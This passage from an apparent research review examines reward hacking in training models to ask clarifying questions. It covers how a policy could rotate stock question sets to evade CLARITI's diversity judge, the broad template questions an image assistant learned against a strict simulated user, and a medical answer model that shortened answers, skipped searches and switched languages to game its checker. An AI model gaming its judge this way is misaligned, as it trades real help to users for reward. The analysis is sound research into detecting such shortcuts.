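| 20 | 90% | 0.75 | 0.77 |

In the same example, a set of three specific questions earned 0.75 when the user could answer only one of them. This is realistic, since about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable in the tests. With 10 stock sets, a policy that never reads the report would therefore earn almost as much as one that writes specific questions, and with 20 it would earn at least as much.

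The calculation favours the stock questions by assuming that every set is as answerable as the first. Twenty sets of three would require 60 different questions, and there may not be 60 that suit most bug reports as well as the first three. A policy that asks one question at a time would need only 20. The judge might also notice similarities between sets that the calculation treats as different.

Training could push a policy toward this kind of rotation. If a template appears in a fraction q of all sets, its chance of avoiding a match is (1 − q)², so a rare template gets a higher reward on average than an equally good common one. GRPO would reinforce the rare template until the two were about equally common. The check would then have replaced one stock question with several, raising the diversity score even though the questions still didn't depend on the report.

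Rotating stock questions would be harder if the judge compared each new set with more of the earlier ones. To have a 95% chance of catching a policy with 10 stock sets, it would need to compare each new set with 29 earlier ones. But it would then also flag nearly every justified request for an error message, because so many reports lack one that the same request would almost always appear in an earlier set.

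Another option is to discard the flagged sets instead of penalizing them. This would reduce the advantage of being rare, but it would remove the pressure to stop using the template. Suppose the judge flags four of the eight sets for a report, and the other four all earn the same reward. Penalizing the flagged sets makes them less likely, but discarding them before calculating the group's average leaves the other four with advantages of zero, so the policy doesn't change.

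### An image assistant trained against a strict user

Pranav M R and colleagues provide the strongest direct evidence on whether a defence lasts, because they trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model and then tested the trained model on people.

The researchers started with detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into at least 20 separate facts, such as that a road sign shows a black horse and buggy. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 of these facts, and the language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a model with 8 billion parameters, could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden fact. It then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden facts that a judge model found in that description.

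The simulated user had the full description but was instructed not to volunteer any information. It was to answer only the most relevant part of a question that asked about several things, and to reply "Ask me about one specific thing" to an open-ended question.

The researchers trained one version of the assistant with a patient user who answered every question and another with an impatient user who could stop at any point. Training used a variant of GRPO with 32 conversations per request, no bonus for varied output and no limit on how far a single update could move the model.

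This test was fairly demanding in its regularization, but not in its length. The researchers stopped the patient-user run at step 283, when the assistant's written reasoning began to grow quickly, from about 1,300 tokens per call at step 275 to 2,200 at step 282. They then used the copy from step 219, the earliest on the plateau. That was a sensible way to get a good assistant, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the questions if training had continued.

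On 78 new requests with the patient user, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden facts. The version trained with the patient user recovered 78.2%, and the version trained with the impatient user 76.4%. When the assistants had to write their descriptions without asking anything, all three recovered between 13.6% and 18.2%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from asking questions, not from better guessing.

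### What the simulated user gave away

A high recovery rate could still come from broad questions that draw out several facts at once. Pranav M R and colleagues checked for this by having a language model audit 667 of the simulated user's answers to each trained assistant.

| | Trained with the patient user | Trained with the impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts per answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
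| Answers that gave two or more hidden facts | 31% | 20% |
| Facts that the assistant had asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Facts that it had asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Facts that the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
| Answers that stated no preference | 15% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that the assistants didn't simply exploit the simulated user, because nearly every fact the user gave was about something they had asked for. An assistant that relied on "Anything else?" would have received mostly volunteered facts or deflections, so this is good evidence against the crudest form of the failure.

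The audit is less reassuring about broad questions, because the user often gave two or more facts per answer when it was supposed to give at most one. If the deflections and "no preference" answers revealed nothing, the other answers to the patient-trained assistant revealed an average of 1.3 hidden facts each. These lapses favor broad questions, since a question that draws out two facts can earn more reward than one that draws out only one.

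Most of the facts also came from questions that named a topic but not the property. For example, if the hidden fact was that the sky is blue, "What should the background look like?" would count as asking by topic. Such a question is narrower than "Can you tell me more?", but it could still be asked about most photographs.

The audit covered only the trained assistants, so it can't show whether training made their questions broader. It also used the same language model that had played the user and judged the descriptions, and a model may fail to detect its own mistakes.

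The assistant's questions in the study with people do seem to have become broader with training. Pranav M R and colleagues had a language model summarize how the trained assistant's questions differed from the untrained one's. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more about what the picture should include. It typically asked questions like "What elements should be included in the scene", while the untrained assistant asked ones like "What color are the lanterns?"

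The trained assistant's question is clearly the more generic of the two, since it would more easily fit other requests. Training against a strict simulated user seems to have replaced specific questions with a reusable template, even though it prevented complete catch-alls. This evidence is qualitative, since the summary doesn't include counts of each kind of question. The published examples are also fragments, and the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer on average, so the rest of each question may have mentioned particular parts of the picture.

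### How people responded to the broader questions

The study with people was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting the data. Its 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Each person did three rounds with the untrained assistant and three with the version trained on the patient user.

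| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the conversation | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Similarity here is a score calculated from numerical representations of the two images. The gain is the difference in this score between an image made from the final description and one made from the participant's first request. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large, but both gains were small, and nobody asked people whether the images looked more alike.

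The benefit seemed to come from the questions. The trained assistant was significantly better on all four of the study's similarity measures after three to five answers, but there was no significant difference after one answer or none.

These results show that skills learned from a strict simulated user can carry over to people, which has not been shown for CLARITI or the information-gain questioner. They also suggest that broad questions can be good ones. Participants' answers were about 17 words longer with the trained assistant, so they were willing to describe several things at once. But they had the photograph in front of them and knew what mattered, so broad questions would probably work less well for bug reports.

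The study compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version. A fixed list of questions about the background, foreground, lighting and main subject might have done just as well, so it isn't clear how much the assistant had learned about choosing questions for a particular picture. In the study with people, the trained assistant also wrote much less reasoning than the untrained version, which could mean either that it had become more efficient at asking questions or that it relied on a stock form.

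### When each fix leads to another shortcut

The image assistant may illustrate a more general problem, in which blocking one shortcut leads a model to another. The clearest example comes from medical question answering, though this too is only an analogy. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the medical literature and answer patients' questions. A second model, the checker, split each answer into claims and checked whether the retrieved evidence supported them. Supported claims raised the reward, and contradicted ones lowered it.

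With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, three problems appeared in turn:

1. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer that can be contradicted. A penalty for very short or badly formatted answers brought the average back up to 216.
2. The model then stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A small bonus for searching raised the share of answers that used a search to 96.6%, but the average length fell again, to 141 characters.
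3. After the researchers limited the number of searches and checks, the model began to answer in Chinese. An instruction to respond in English stopped this.

After all these fixes, the answers scored 0.601 for similarity to answers written by physicians. A much smaller checker, trained on clinical text and used without the fixes, produced answers that scored 0.600.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker with a moderate signal is better than one with a strong signal, where strength is the share of claims the checker marks as supported. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, and weaker than the evidence for the sequence of shortcuts itself. They trained each version only once, and a third checker, which marked nearly every claim as neutral and so gave practically no signal, led to a score of 0.599. The smaller checker also marked 85.3% of claims as supported when they used it to train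 a different model, without causing the same decline.

They also argue that stronger regularization wouldn't solve the problem, because it limits the size of each update but doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward. Halving the checker's influence on the reward didn't restore the quality achieved with the smaller checker. For clarifying questions, this suggests that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point would mostly delay the spread of a stock question that earns high reward.

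Work on clarifying questions has gone through similar steps, though in separate studies. When Deng and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user, their model asked catch-all questions. When Pranav M R and colleagues used a strict one, their assistant asked broad questions about a topic. The next fix would be to make the simulated user reject broad questions too, but a model could then ask about one popular property, such as the background colour, in every conversation. These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show that a single model would go through all the steps.

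The checker that labelled at least 97% of claims as neutral during training is accurate on standard tests. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves on the outputs a model produces in training. To test CLARITI's diversity check for this problem, researchers would need to record the share of question sets the judge flags at each stage of training, and have people label a sample of those sets to see whether they agree with the judge.
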